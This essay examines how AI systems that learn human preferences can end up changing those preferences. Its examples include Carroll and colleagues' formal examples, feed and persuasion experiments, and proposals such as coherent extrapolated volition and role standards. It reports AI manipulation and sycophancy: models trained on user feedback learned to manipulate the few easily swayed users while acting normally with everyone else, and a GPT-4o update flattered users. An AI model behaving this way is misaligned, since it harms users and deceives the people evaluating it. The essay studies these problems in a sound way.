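A setting is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. A policy influences her if it makes her reward functions develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences her. This definition deliberately includes influence that is only a side effect, so a system can have an influence incentive without representing the person's preferences.

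A defender of a single reward function could include θ in the state, as with the man whose tastes changed with age. Carroll and colleagues reply that this leaves open the main question of which self's scores should count. If the designer lets θ at each moment determine the reward for that moment, that is a decision to serve whichever self is present. Once the designer has decided whose scores count, an ordinary Markov decision process can always represent that decision, provided that the state includes the whole history.

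### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. With his original views, Bob scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, even for times when he would be a conspiracy theorist, while as a conspiracy theorist he scores it at 100, even for times when he would hold his original views.

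Suppose that the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory at each of H steps, and that each step gets the score Bob would give it at that moment. The first costs 100 and each later one earns 100:

total = −100 + 100 × (H − 1)

Suppose also that the original Bob gives 10 to each step in which the system does nothing. Over two steps, converting him earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. The totals are 100 and 30 over three steps, and 800 and 100 over ten, so a system that maximises this objective will convert him in both of the longer cases.

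The result depends on whose scores the system adds up. For three steps, the totals are:

| Whose scores count | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |

Adding Bob's scores together assumes that 100 from the converted Bob means as much as 100 from the original one. Defending the first row on the grounds that Bob is better off, since he spends most of his time enjoying what he sees, depends on that assumption. Pettigrew faced the same problem of comparing scores from different selves when weighing Blandine's.

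Another example shows how much depends on this assumption. A system can put a woman into a state in which she gives everything higher scores. Normally she gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to interference, while in the altered state she gives 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone in both states, so the setting is not normatively ambiguous. Yet over ten steps, leaving her alone earns a total of 50, while interfering at every step but the last earns 185. A system that maximised the sum of her moment-by-moment scores would therefore interfere, although she objects to this both before and after her state changes.

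### Making Derek a poet

If a system uses only the scores a person would have given at the start, it gains nothing by making him easier to please, but it may still lead him into a life he will dislike. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it will not make him happy. He is not pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it and give each step a score of −10.

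An assistant that serves Derek's initial desire will make him a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as it runs, even though this destroys that desire. Because his later scores do not count, it would do the same however unhappy the later Derek became.

Carroll and colleagues consider this outcome undesirable, but they admit that readers may disagree. Derek knew that poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway, and some people value an achievement more than their contentment. The case against the assistant is stronger if only its encouragement now keeps him from giving up poetry.

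Serving only someone's initial desire can also keep him from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward function, the best policy under that function is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him again if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob what he wants every month may not help, because each time the converted Bob will ask for more of the same.

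### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self present at each step | Converts Bob because he will enjoy the result |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Locks in early preferences, or makes Derek a poet |
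| Natural-shift reward | The selves the person would have had without the system | Makes Derek a poet, because without the system he would have kept his ambition |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self present at each step, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present self, for the next step only | Can still influence people in a single step, and cannot plan |
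| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers authoritative | Somebody has to choose that self, and serving it can still change the person |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every self the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

The final-reward objective has an odd solution in Derek's case, which is to encourage him to keep writing until the last step and then stop encouraging him. His ambition then returns, so when he looks back, he approves of the years he disliked as a poet.

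Unambiguous desirability requires that every self the person could become should rate the system's policy at least as highly as doing nothing:

expected score of policy under R_θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing under R_θ, for every θ

The system picks a passing policy only if no other passing policy would be better for some selves and worse for none. This rule doesn't require the scores of different selves to be on a common scale. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the undecided Taylor all think that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

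In Bob's case, the original Bob would reject any conspiracy theory, so the system can only leave him alone. This seems right for Bob, but the rule gives a veto to every self that some policy could produce, including selves that only manipulation would create. If a system could turn Alice into someone who hates being told what to eat, that possible Alice could veto the help the actual Alice asked for.

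Carroll and colleagues also match existing training methods to these objectives. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over a long period resembles real-time reward, because people click according to what they want at the time. RLHF resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, since raters judge an answer after reading all of it. If each whole answer counts as a step, it resembles myopic reward. These comparisons depend on strong simplifications, such as assuming the system can tell a person's cognitive state. When paid raters judge other people's conversations, training gives the system an incentive to influence the raters, which need not involve changing what its users want.

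### Planning further ahead, or less far

A designer might try to remove the incentive by limiting how far ahead the system plans. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so a system that plans only a few steps ahead will never discover them. Others take effect quickly but bring their benefits slowly, as with Bob, so over a short period the benefits don't make up for the initial loss.

But a short horizon can also lead a system to ignore the later harm its influence causes. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes readers trust the site less later. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. They also point out that a longer horizon might let a recommender learn to make people addicted, which takes longer than getting a click with a misleading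 headline.

They prove a more general result for a simplified setting in which a person has two possible reward functions, the effects of actions are certain and influence is permanent. If the average real-time reward after influence can be higher than the best average without it, influence is optimal over a long enough horizon. This holds however much the person initially dislikes being influenced, because a one-off loss of reward matters less as the number of steps grows.

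Influence can also be the better choice only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, the first two steps of influence give a reward of −10 each, and later steps give 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. Doing nothing gives 1 per step. Influence yields more total reward for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones, so a designer who tested the system only at 5 and 20 steps would not find the problem.

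It can even be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site always recommends the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and regularly retrains its predictions on the sessions its recommendations produced. Each recommendation looks like a one-step choice, but it depends on a prediction about the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session.

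### What counts as doing nothing

The definition of influence compares a system with a baseline in which it does nothing, but for many systems it is unclear what doing nothing would mean. A social media feed, for example, has to put posts in some order. Researchers have compared ranked feeds with chronological feeds, random recommendations, other ranking systems and having no account. Each comparison could produce a different estimate of how much the ranking influences people. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing real news as doing nothing, and they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

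*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence instead of banning it. A designer sets one maximum for how far the system may shift someone's preferences in a single step and another for the total shift over a period, both measured against a baseline policy. This would let the system give people some help with changing, which the constrained objective forbids. But this approach also needs a baseline, and a limit on the size of a shift cannot distinguish good changes from bad ones. A limit high enough to let an AI tutor teach a bored student to love symphonies might also be high enough to let a system convert Bob.

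The examples also depend on numbers that Carroll and colleagues chose. If the original Bob scored his conversion at −1,000 instead of −100, converting him would not be worthwhile until the thirteenth step. A critic could say that if Bob really objects, his score should be low enough to rule out conversion at any horizon. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the original Bob could lower his again, indefinitely. They chose values that a person might plausibly report if asked, and a real learner would have nothing better to work with.

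They raise the most serious difficulty themselves. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is glad of the nudges and wants more of them, even for times when she will be tired. The numbers and transitions are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. Any objective that uses only this mathematical structure must give the same result for both. To distinguish them, the designer would have to add something about exercise and conspiracy theories, or about how each change came about.

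These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often real systems change what people want. The model's θ also combines things that an experiment should try to separate. If a real person like Bob started clicking on conspiracy videos, he might have come to believe them, he might be curious but unconvinced, or he might want more of them in his feed whether or not they are true.

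### Experiments on ranked feeds

Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The experiment lasted three months around the 2020 US election and included more than 20,000 people on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political knowledge, their views on issues and their feelings about the other party did not detectably change.

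In a companion experiment, also lasting three months, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) showed roughly 23,000 Facebook users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources. They found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

These are large studies, and they count against the idea that a ranked feed quickly reshapes people's politics. But most participants had used ranked feeds for years, and three months without one may not undo the effects. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) added that Meta had introduced emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the ranked feed in the comparison differed somewhat from the usual one. Neither experiment shows whether people came to want different things from their feeds. People may have spent less time on a time-ordered feed simply because it was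 duller.

In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks (Gauthier et al., 2026). People who switched from the time-ordered feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

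The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off. This probably explains some of the difference between the effects of turning the ranking on and turning it off. A researcher who only turned it off would have concluded that it had no influence, which is a concrete example of the baseline problem. A value learner that treated the accounts people follow as evidence of their tastes would have learned tastes that the ranking helped to produce.

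Policy priorities are the closest of the outcomes in these three experiments to a measure of what people want. But a change in priorities may still come from a change in belief. Someone who sees more posts about crime may want the government to act on it only because she now thinks there is more of it.

Feelings can change faster. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to show about 1,250 X users either more or less content expressing hostility towards the other party. Over ten days, this moved their feelings about that party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, but the extension only rearranged posts already in people's feeds.

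The best evidence about wanting comes from studies of how much people value social media. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Afterwards, these people used Facebook less than the comparison group and asked for less money to give it up again. They may have lost a habit, which would mean that using Facebook had helped to create their desire for it. Or they may have discovered that they had never enjoyed Facebook as much as they thought, and so had been wrong about what they wanted.

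A later experiment by Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) supports the first explanation. The researchers paid people to use their phones less for about three weeks, and those people still used them less in the weeks after the payments stopped, as one would expect if use is habit-forming. Many people who were given a tool for limiting their own future use also used it and cut down. They seem to have resembled Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and a recommender that learned from their clicks would have given their unwanted desire full weight.

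### Training on approval

Chatbots learn from approval more directly than feeds do. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that human raters, and models trained to predict their ratings, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Carroll and colleagues expect the final-reward objective to produce sycophancy, since flattery can improve a rater's opinion of the answer she is judging.

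OpenAI provided a public example in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw it about three days later. The company said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the standard test results looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

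Here the raters were also the users, so the incentive was closer to the one in Alice's case than it is when a company trains on paid raters' judgements. The episode is evidence about the model's behaviour, but nobody measured whether users' beliefs or desires changed, and a few days would have been a short time in which to look for lasting effects. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested and the company restored it for paying customers. Those users had clearly come to want that model, though we don't know how much its flattery contributed.

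Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) directly measured how sycophantic models affect people in experiments with about 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. The study measured these beliefs, intentions and ratings straight after the conversation, so the effects may not have lasted.

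In a month-long study, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it sought a relationship with the user. They reported signs that people kept wanting to talk to such chatbots, although heavy use did not detectably improve their psychological or social wellbeing. An AI system that treated their continued use as evidence of what was good for them would have been misled.

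Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when language models are trained on user feedback for longer, using simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. When only 2 per cent of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to detect from average ratings. The experiment shows that training can produce manipulation, but not whether manipulation changes people's desires, because simulated users have none.

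Designers sometimes influence raters on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an attempt to make people's choices fit the algorithm's model of how people choose, by training the raters or changing the question they are asked. Every version that involved training led to more accurate reward functions. The training may only have helped raters express settled judgements, or it may have shaped preferences they were still constructing.

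### Persuasion in conversation

Several experiments have tested whether AI systems can change people's minds when told to. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had about 2,200 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a language model that argued against it. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Bob's beliefs change in the opposite direction, and a 2026 study by Costello's group found that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. But Bob then comes to want to see more of them, and a change in belief does not show that a person's wants have changed in this way.

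*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems changed people's ratings by 4.6 points more than champion debaters did. Of the people who first opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

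The advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to human writing speed and length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

This suggests that much of the change was in people's beliefs about what the policies would do. A woman who wants to reduce child poverty may switch from opposing a benefit to supporting it because she now thinks it works, even though her aim has not changed. If the claim that persuaded her was false, a learner that took her new rating at face value would support a benefit that does not serve that aim.

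The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. Giving away part of a pound is weak evidence of how much someone cares about children abroad. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite their own earlier work, in which the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so neither can be inferred from the other.

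In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated them a second time, five to ten months after the conversation. The effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. When people who had talked about the charity received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and many participants did not return, but the results fit the panel surveys, in which lasting change was rare.

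If a learner asked people for their views just after such a conversation, about 11 points of the 13-point shift it recorded would be gone within a year. Some methods for handling changing preferences give more weight to recent ratings, which would make this error worse. Waiting several months would help after a single conversation, but many people talk to AI systems every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. If they did, the learner might never be able to ask people for their views after its own influence had worn off.

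## Proposals for what a machine should aim at instead

Researchers have proposed several things a machine could aim at without assuming that a person has one consistent, lasting set of desires. An example makes these proposals easier to compare. In January, Ruth asks her AI assistant to keep her off gambling sites. In June, she asks it to let her back on. A learner that pools the two requests will treat her as undecided, though she may have been sure both times.

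### Asking again

Stuart Russell, who defined inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng, argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. The uncertainty gives it a reason to let people correct it.

Suppose Ruth's assistant estimates a 70 per cent chance that unblocking the sites is worth 10 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −30. Unblocking them at once has an expected value of −2, and refusing has a value of 0. If the assistant asks first and Ruth answers correctly, it unblocks the sites only when that is good for her, which has an expected value of 7. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proved in 2017 that an uncertain machine never does worse, on its own estimates, by leaving such a decision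 to a rational person.

Ruth may not be rational about gambling. If q is the chance that she says yes when gambling would be bad for her, then:

value of asking = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 × q = 7 − 9q

When q is above about 0.78, the assistant does better to refuse without asking. How much it defers to her therefore depends on its behavioural model, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it cannot infer that model from her behaviour alone.

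Russell's proposal makes the machine uncertain about what the person wants but keeps all three assumptions about the person. An assistant that asks Ruth every month can follow her as she changes, which relaxes the assumption of stability. But the calculation still depends on unblocking the sites having some definite value to her, which her answer reveals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that Russell himself counts changing preferences among the difficulties for this approach.

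A deeper problem is that asking helps to produce the answer if, as Slovic argued, people construct preferences while answering. *Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, cites experiments in which people liked a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died. Ruth's assistant could ask, "Shall I unblock the sites?" or "You were losing £300 a month when you had me block these. Has anything changed?" She might say yes to the first question but decide against gambling after hearing the second. Leaving January out would influence her too, because it would affect what she thinks about.

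Russell's defenders can reply that a machine could take the effects of its own questions into account. Kanwal and Tran sketch a model that separates what a system does from how it presents the choice, and lets both affect what the person wants and believes next. An assistant with such a model could ask the same question in several ways and act only if the answer stays the same. This would work if Ruth has a settled preference. If her answer changes with the wording, she has no settled preference, and the assistant must still decide whether to block the sites.

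### What she would want if she knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in one sense he wants box B, which Yudkowsky calls his volition. He proposes that an extremely powerful AI should act on the volition of humankind, or "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would look for coherence in what people would want after this extrapolation, so the proposal does not assume that their present desires are coherent and stable.

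The extrapolation corrects more than factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he wants to protect other people. His real motive is hatred of Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. A machine could treat Ruth's wish to gamble the same way if she hoped to become someone with no urge to bet.

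Yudkowsky defined three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

| Measure | Meaning | How it might apply to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | After more thought, she might go either way |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | She would resent the block, and also resent its removal |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to her now | Short if a reminder of her losses would convince her, long if she could not understand the reason at all |

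High values should weaken the case for causing an outcome more than the case for preventing one. If a wish is too chaotic to extrapolate, an early version of the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. The distinction between causing and preventing is hard to apply to Ruth, because a designer could describe either the gambling or the assistant's refusal as the thing to prevent.

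Yudkowsky was writing about a superintelligence that serves humankind, and he gave different advice for everyday life. He thought a helpful friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, and should defer to him if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. But he did not think a genie would be helping Fred if it warned him about a dangerous wish and then granted it because he insisted. So what Ruth's assistant should do depends partly on whether it is more like a friend or a genie.

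The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is drawn to the idea that our values are what we would care about under ideal conditions, but doubts that it can provide an authoritative answer about what we value. People's goals are not written down somewhere in their brains, so a designer can't check that making people better informed leaves those goals unchanged. On this theory, a person values whatever the idealizing procedure produces, and different procedures may give different results. The result may also depend on the order of events, such as which of two books someone reads first.

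Carlsmith imagines a novel with no false statements or logical errors that regularly turns altruists into egoists. It is unclear whether an altruist's ideal self should read it. Beforehand she would call the effect brainwashing, and afterwards she would say the book had opened her eyes. He also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. His present self would prefer happy puppies. He cannot tell whether this other self has discovered something precious or become an alien.

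Giving people all the facts would correct mistakes like Fred's about the boxes, but Ruth still would not know how much excitement is worth compared with savings. A designer could use whichever procedure Ruth favours now, but she may be as divided about procedures as she is about gambling. The designer could instead use the procedure her ideal self would approve of. Carlsmith objects that this test is too easy to pass, because a process that changed her values could also make her approve of it.

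Carlsmith accepts that reasonable procedures may still converge, or at least agree on enough to be useful. Few of his ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, and a word like "bald" is useful even though it has no sharp boundary. Most ways of informing Ruth would probably lead her to avoid losing her home, but they might lead her to different choices about a small weekly bet. An assistant could act where the procedures agree and otherwise leave the decision to her, in which case it would need Russell's method for the hardest cases.

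### No rational person inside

Economists who want to help people avoid mistakes face a similar problem. Some treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They argue that these economists describe the shell in detail but assume the agent inside is rational and never explain its psychology.

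One of their examples is a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had just received the same mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, even though both groups could go home with the same things. Losing a mug seems to feel worse than failing to gain one, which explains the difference but does not show which price is the mistake.

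In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to eat a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, than those who chose after lunch. A designer might want to remove the influence of hunger, but having just eaten also affects the choice, so neither time of day gives a preference free of such influences.

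Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, as when someone pays more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Those tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever her opinion. If Ruth wants to bet because she thinks a run of losses makes a win more likely, her assistant can likewise treat this as an error. If she knows the odds and likes the excitement, the assistant has no comparable ranking to correct her with.

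*The Econ within or the Econ above* answers that purification does not need a psychologically implausible inner agent. The paper bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. But a student who valued the mug at $3.12 in both situations would be just as consistent as one who valued it at $7.12 in both, so consistency alone does not determine which price to use.

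The disagreement may also be narrower than it first appeared. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the main targets of the original criticism, argued that his view differed from the behavioural economists' view. In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that he did not fully endorse the approach they were criticising.

### Building a utility function from fragments

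Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner needs normative assumptions, and in 2019 Armstrong set out a research programme that would make some of them explicit. It starts from partial preferences, which are judgements people make when they imagine a situation. Ruth might imagine an evening of online poker and think it better than an evening alone. Each judgement covers only a few features of the world, and many judgements conflict. The machine would weight each judgement, adjust the weights using the person's preferences about their own preferences, and combine the results into one utility function, which would give it a coherent aim without assuming that the person is coherent.

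Suppose Ruth's wish to gamble has a weight of 6 and her wish to protect her savings has a weight of 4. She also wishes cravings had less influence on her. If the machine therefore halves the weight of her wish to gamble, to 3, it will keep the gambling sites blocked. But by June she may think she was too frightened in January, and wish fear had less influence on her too. If the machine also halves the weight of her wish to save, to 2, it will unblock the sites.

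Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argue in *The self-unalignment problem* that second-order preferences only move the conflict up a level, an objection similar to Watson's against Frankfurt. There may be many combinations of desires and second-order desires that fit together. Ruth would have no inner conflict if she were cautious and wanted to stay cautious, or if she were carefree and wanted to stay carefree. A machine that tried to resolve the actual Ruth's conflicts might arrive at either version, depending on which conflict it dealt with first.

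A commenter raised a similar objection with Armstrong, pointing out that psychological theories divide the mind into different parts, so a machine might synthesise a different utility function depending on which theory it used. Armstrong agreed, but replied that the result only has to be good enough, and asked whether any of the results would be dramatically wrong. The commenter also said that he had no preference between tea and coffee until somebody asked him. Armstrong suggested that the commenter's tastes, his general liking for pleasure and his views about how to make choices might settle the matter.

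This is a good answer for drinks, since either would do. It is less reassuring for Ruth, because one acceptable synthesis might unblock the sites and another might keep them blocked, and she could lose her savings if they were unblocked. Armstrong's standard would require a way to recognise a dramatically wrong result before the machine acted on it.

### Serving the parts

Kulveit and Hadshar think that most proposals skip an earlier question. If a machine is aligned with Ruth when it does what she wants, is Ruth aligned with herself? Under most definitions of alignment, the answer is unclear or no. Kulveit and Hadshar model a person as a set of parts that have different goals but share a picture of the world, together with a process that turns those goals into actions. This model does not assume a single subject, but they do not claim that every part is an agent.

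They find three ways of dealing with inner conflict in existing proposals, mostly without anyone having stated them:

| What the machine serves | What it neglects | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person's overall decision | Parts that lost the internal argument | Asked to make someone more productive, it gets her to stop caring about friends and art |
| The separate parts | The person's own way of settling conflicts | Asked to book a couple's holiday, it chooses a horrible place because it has worked out that the user really wants to break up |
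| Everything about the person, learned by one large model | How learning and added computing power shift the balance | Values that are easy to represent grow at the expense of the rest |

An assistant that serves Ruth's overall decision will unblock the sites when she tells it to. One that seeks a compromise between the different parts of her might let her bet £10 a week, a limit she did not ask for in either January or June.

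Better bargaining might still treat the parts unfairly. Andrew Critch studied machines that serve several parties with different beliefs. He proved that if a machine's policy cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off, the policy must, over time, give priority to the party whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. Suppose that Ruth's cautious side expects disaster every week and her gambling side expects small losses. If the losses are usually small, the machine will gradually favour the gambling side. Kulveit and Hadshar call this result "somewhat cruel", because a part could lose influence by predicting badly, however important its values are. Markets have a related weakness, since they would favour parts with simple values, which take less computation to pursue.

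In the discussion of their essay, one commenter proposed giving up on human values and building machines that do what people say without causing damage. Another replied that damage is no easier to define, since people disagree about whether some kinds of surgery harm a body or improve it. The proposal also doesn't settle Ruth's case, because she has said two incompatible things and the assistant would still need to know whether gambling would damage her.

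One fair complaint is that Kulveit and Hadshar explain what is wrong with other proposals without offering an aim that a designer could use in training. Their recommendation, which they describe as a personal guess, is to develop a theory of how the intentions of parts and wholes affect each other. They also reject leaving the problem to more advanced AI, because today's systems already serve people with conflicting desires and must handle those conflicts somehow.

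### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that, instead of aiming to satisfy preferences, a system with a narrow job should meet the standards appropriate to that job, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. Ruth's requests would still be evidence of how to help her, but her preferences would not have to be coherent or stable, and the assistant would not have to decide which Ruth is the real one.

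Britain already has a standard of this kind for gambling. People who want to stop can bar themselves from licensed gambling websites through GAMSTOP, a national scheme. They choose a minimum period and cannot end it early, even if they ask calmly. The shortest period is six months, so Ruth's request in June would come too soon.

It matters who writes the standards. Gambling companies are affected by them too, and a firm that earned money from Ruth's bets might define a good assistant as one that never refuses a customer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that people with different interests could all agree to. They distinguish this kind of agreement from adding up everyone's preferences. They also expect different AI systems to follow different standards.

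Negotiators have unstable preferences too, but negotiation changes when people express them. Someone who helps to write a rule about gambling is usually not craving a bet as she does so, and she has to think about other people's cases as well as her own. This helps when the trouble comes from short-lived urges. It helps less when someone's outlook has changed for good, since a rule that protects most people may be wrong for her. Letting users choose among assistants with different standards would not help much either, because Ruth would have chosen a strict one in January and would choose a lenient one in June.

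### Judging how a change came about

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that changes in people's values can be legitimate or illegitimate. In her view, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, including how far the person can direct it, and not only on what they end up wanting. Judging the process might distinguish Diana's nudges to exercise from Bob's conversion, even though the numbers in the two cases were the same.

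*Constructive Alignment* expresses a similar idea as a set of constraints. The machine tries to improve a person's wellbeing, as well as it can estimate it, but may only use policies that meet certain conditions. One is the cap on how far it may shift her preferences. Another is inner coherence, which concerns four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The machine measures how much these layers disagree at each time t, and the total must stay below a limit:

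sum over t of γ^t × (disagreement between layers at time t) ≤ limit

Here γ is at most 1 and can give later conflicts less weight. Three more conditions apply. At the end of a chosen period, the person should not wish that events had gone differently. Errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences should not grow. The less certain the machine is about what she wants, the more it should protect her ability to shape her own future.

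Under these conditions, Ruth's assistant could not encourage her to think that she was due a win. If it was unsure what she wanted, it would have a reason to make her wait, because a waiting period is easier to reverse than a large loss. The conditions also have to be applied together. The assistant could make Ruth more coherent by persuading her not to care about her savings, and only the cap on influence or her later regret might rule this out. Her regret depends on the date. In July, after a big win, she might approve of the assistant's decision, but regret it by December.

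Kanwal and Tran admit that someone must still judge which changes are improvements. For example, they concede that a baseline of minimal intervention is a poor guide to addiction, where a person may need an intervention to regain control over her life. If Ruth is addicted, the assistant should perhaps try to change what she wants, but the same behaviour would be manipulation if she is not. Their formulas do not determine whether she is addicted or how large any of the limits should be.

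They defend this by arguing that any system that shapes people already relies on such judgements, usually without stating them, and that writing the judgements down lets other people examine and dispute them. They would also demand more of systems that are persistent, personal and influential than of those with slight effects. Their defence is a good argument for stating the limits, but it does not settle whether Ruth, her family, the company or a regulator should set them.

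### Three versions of Ruth's request

What each proposal implies depends on how Ruth comes to ask. She might ask at two in the morning, hoping to win back last year's losses. She might ask on a quiet afternoon because some friends are each betting £5 on a football match. Or she might ask just as calmly after her assistant has spent weeks showing her betting tips, which revived her interest. The table gives the most natural reading of each proposal, though a designer could sometimes defend a different one:

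| What the assistant does | At 2 a.m., to win back losses | Calmly, for a £5 bet with friends | Calmly, after weeks of betting tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows her latest decision | Unblocks | Unblocks | Unblocks |
| Asks her and defers, while allowing for error | Gives her answer little weight | Unblocks | Unblocks, unless it allows for its own influence |
| Extrapolates what she would want | Keeps the block | Unblocks | Depends on whether it starts from Ruth before or after the tips |
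| Synthesises her partial preferences | Keeps the block if she wants cravings to count for less | Unblocks | Probably unblocks |
| Bargains between her parts | Allows small bets | Allows small bets | Allows small bets |
| Applies a fixed-term standard | Keeps the block | Keeps the block | Keeps the block |
| Limits its influence on her | Keeps the block | Unblocks | Keeps the block |

Most of the proposals would restrain Ruth when she makes her request at two in the morning, so that case does little to help a designer choose between them. Only under the fixed-term standard would the assistant refuse her the £5 bet, even though she is calm and the stakes are tiny. The designer could allow exceptions for people who have clearly changed, but the assistant would then have to judge whether Ruth had changed, which the fixed term was meant to avoid.

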